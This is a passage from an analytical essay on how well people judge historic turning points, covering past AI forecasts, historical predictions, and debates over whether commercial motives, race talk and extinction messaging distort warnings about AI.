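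Contemporaries are poor judges of what will prove historic, though they do better than chance. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.95 million US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They scored each cable by how its author had marked it, for example as secret or for the attention of senior officials. Government historians later chose 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy. In one test, 770 cables counted as historic based on the diplomats' markings, but the historians had chosen only 17 of them. A computer model that also used the cables' text picked out 200, of which the historians had chosen 27.

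The diplomats' success rate of 2.2% was still about 25 times what random picking would achieve. Their sense of importance was evidence, but too weak to make up for how rare historic cables are. It may be more reliable in extreme cases, since eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. MacAskill considered factors of 10 and 100 when he estimated how much impressive signs should raise the odds that a century is the most influential. The diplomats' factor of 25 falls within that range, although judging a cable is very different from judging a century.

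### Early predictions of human-level machines

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), which includes the text of their lecture, points out that a computer took until 1997 to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, four times as long as Simon and Newell expected.

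Simon and Newell had little evidence. They mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that proved theorems and one that played checkers fairly well, and they admitted that successful examples were "still very few". Some early researchers also wrongly assumed that a machine that mastered chess would have the core of human intelligence, and that psychologists would soon work out how people think. Predictions about AI now rest on many more measurements, though people can still misjudge how much a test result shows about work outside the test.

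Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources and concluded that some early researchers were overoptimistic, but that people often exaggerate how much. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most notorious prediction attributed to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs.

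Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. From about 1973, few experts thought it possible in the medium term. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow jobs, such as configuring orders for computers. The common story that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in twenty years is therefore wrong about much of the field's history.

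In three forecasts, I. J. Good placed a breakthrough in machine intelligence 16 to 24 years away. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. In AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024. We would expect this gap to shrink if the event were approaching, but growing enthusiasm could also shrink it.

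### Other turning points

Religious groups have often expected the world to change completely within their lifetimes. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1844. Tens of thousands of Americans believed him, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October. When the day passed, many gave up, but others decided that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven.

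Secular forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because harvests grew more than he expected. Farmers in Asia were already planting new kinds of wheat and rice that yielded much more.

The nuclear physicists of 1939 to 1945 were right to think they were at a turning point. Months after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard and others found that each split released about two neutrons, which could split further atoms. A chain reaction grows if each split causes, on average, more than one further split. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, largely written by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such a reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than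 six years later. A software-driven intelligence explosion has a similar condition, that *r* must exceed 1, but the physicists could test theirs in a laboratory, and by 1942 they had a working reactor.

The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb predicted the technology better than its consequences. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago correctly warned that using the bomb without notice would lead to an arms race. But many physicists thought there would soon be a nuclear war unless a world government was formed, and neither has happened in the eighty years since. The German project they thought they were racing never came close to a bomb.

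A list of failed predictions cannot show how often people are right to believe they are at a turning point, because it leaves out the successes. It also leaves out the times when people failed to notice a turning point. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, Keynes described a comfortable Londoner just before the First World War who ordered goods from all over the world by telephone and thought this was normal and permanent. Armus, in *An Embarrassing Confession*, uses this passage to argue that assuming things will stay the same is as natural a mistake as overrating one's own time. A fair test needs to count both the times people believed they were at a turning point and the times they did not, and how often they were right in each case.

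| | The moment was decisive | The moment was not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **People thought it was** | Nuclear physicists, 1939–1945 | Miller's followers, 1844 |
| **Most people did not** | Londoners, early 1914 | Most years in history |

Armus opens with another case that belongs in the top left of the table. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals, saying this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The king did so and founded the first Chinese empire. His dynasty fell within fifteen years, but later dynasties kept much of its system of government. Li Si also had much to gain if the king believed him, and he later became chancellor.

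No record of past warnings can include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to count it. Such a record can show that people have predicted extinction too readily, but our survival does not show that the risk was always small.

Even with a complete list, the predictions would be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that long-range predictions were often too vague to judge. Karnofsky looked widely for systematic evidence about past futurists and reported in Cold Takes that their record was mainly hard to assess.

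### Shared assumptions

Matthew Connelly, a historian who co-wrote *Predicting history*, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present". A small community can strengthen this tendency, because its members hear the same arguments from people they trust and may mistake agreement for confirmation. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Counting each forecast separately would therefore overstate the amount of independent evidence.

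*Big bang, low bar* (2024), an essay on how people dismiss extreme risks, cites a Washington Post article in which critics said claims about the dangers of AI sounded "closer to a religion than research". There are some similarities, such as a coming event that will either save or destroy humanity. But Miller's remaining followers kept their date by moving the event to a place where no one could check, while believers in an AI juncture make some claims that others can test. If time horizons stopped growing or agents became reliably obedient, part of their case would fail.

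A small community can also be right before everyone else. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) recalls attending a 2015 conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can. He was dismayed by how much they talked about AI and published an article saying so. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. He now thinks they were worse at predicting than he had believed.

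Matthews says he was "extremely, extremely" obviously wrong to dismiss the group, and the growth of AI since 2015 supports him. That growth shows the group was right about AI's importance, but it doesn't show that the group is right about catastrophe or about a particular year. Matthews also notes that an earlier group of technological enthusiasts, the Extropians, had a poor record. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded research on AI risk.

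### Money and rules

Founders of AI companies have reasons to say the stakes are high. Investors pay more for a technology that will transform the world, talented people want to work on it, and politicians want to meet the person building it. Amodei's warnings about humanity's future came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its valuation was approaching $1 trillion in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI's $862 billion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building God*. Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* repeats the accusation that such warnings are "doom trolling".

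Karpf makes the case more carefully in his reply to Amodei's September essay. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. An investor who believes that figure already accepts much of the argument that AI will transform the world.

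AI companies' sales pitch depends on AI being powerful, but it is less clear that calling AI dangerous also brings in money, since warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction drives investment, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. Quartz suspected marketing when Amodei's January essay appeared on the same day as an update to Claude. The timing is weak evidence, because such coincidences are likely when a company updates its products often.

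Karpf also objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. The company wants the government to require the kinds of tests and audits it already carries out, so rivals would have more to change. He is especially doubtful about outside evaluators with desks inside the company. Banks accept resident examiners because the law requires them to and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much will probably depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

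METR's conduct so far counts somewhat against this. It told the public that Anthropic's evidence on misalignment was far from adequate, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But the pressures Karpf describes would build up over years, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

Others think the warnings are a way to keep out competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic medicines so that no generic can pass. It focuses on the risk to developers who publish their models, since a government could block any models that fail safety tests. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, agrees that large laboratories can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can, but asks whether the alternative is to let each company judge its own models. In November, Amodei proposed limiting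 his rules to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms but still affect a newcomer that caught up.

### What a motive does to a warning

Commercial motives can't explain how the belief began. Good was writing about an intelligence explosion in 1959, and Vinge and Bostrom developed the idea before anyone could make much money from it. At the 2015 conference, before OpenAI existed, Matthews met Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who now shapes Claude's character. Alberto points out that Amodei also called for safety rules long before he could influence them. In these cases the belief came first and led people into the business. Money could still explain why some of them don't change their minds, since a founder who stopped believing in powerful AI would have a lot to lose.

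Some people have also made personal sacrifices to warn about AI. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Armus mentions an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,319 employees of leading AI laboratories. Many of them would probably earn more if their companies moved faster, so greed is a poor explanation for signing. People who give these warnings may still want attention or their friends' approval, and hardly anyone who has thought about AI for years is completely neutral.

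Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's motive should weaken a warning. Suppose a researcher with nothing to gain would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The warning multiplies the odds by 8, so a listener who had put the probability of danger at 20% should raise it to 67%. Suppose instead that a chief executive who benefits from the warning would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. That warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the same listener should go from 20% to 27%. The executive may be sincere, but the listener learns little because the executive would probably have given the same warning if the danger were not real.

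This discount applies to testimony, not to arguments that people can check for themselves. If a company publishes a mathematical proof and a computer checks every step, the company's motives don't affect whether the proof is correct. But much of the evidence on whether AI itself caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up is secret, so a reader has to consider who is making the claim. Lawfare recommends that policymakers consider Amodei's views with "a degree of healthy skepticism".

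The same reason for doubt applies to people who say there is little to fear. Huang's company sells AI chips and would sell fewer in a slowdown, and Zuckerberg's company is trying to catch up with the leaders.

### Talk of a race

In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their work to argue that the idea of a race makes precautions look like obstacles and rival laboratories less willing to cooperate. In the simplest option-value example, a government should wait unless it thinks its rival has more than a 44% chance of moving first. A speech that raised the government's estimate from 40% to 50% would make it rush, even if the rival had no plans to move first. The rival might then see the rush and start racing too.

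The Manhattan Project also shows how hard it can be to stop a race once the reason for it has gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then because he saw no further reason to build the bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

Some critics think the race between the United States and China began in much the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one critic who calls the race largely "a fiction", says almost nobody outside the West promotes it in its stronger forms, and says the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. It also cites reporters who found officials in President Biden's administration unusually blunt in private about wanting to beat China. Those officials seem to have believed in the race, but their belief does not show that China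 was also racing.

American politicians use the AI race with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". It argues that such talk makes domestic regulation less ambitious and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Speeches like this show how politicians defend a policy, but not what caused it, since a senator who dislikes regulation might oppose it even if China had no AI companies.

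### Crisis powers and public opinion

Talk of a crisis can also be an excuse for giving governments powers that they later use for other purposes. Tarrow found that secrecy spread through American law after the 2001 attacks. Secret evidence began to appear in ordinary criminal cases, and government contractors used state secrets protections to defend themselves in patent and employment disputes. Few people objected because the changes were small and mostly hard to notice. AI could bring similar changes. Anthropic withheld evidence about its speed-up partly because the details might help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something merely embarrassing.

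Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

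One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether such warnings change what governments regulate or which research receives funding.

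Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. If founders talk about extinction to win over voters, they have probably chosen the wrong message, although investors and recruits may react differently. The study came before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, and people may respond more strongly to a danger they have seen in the news.
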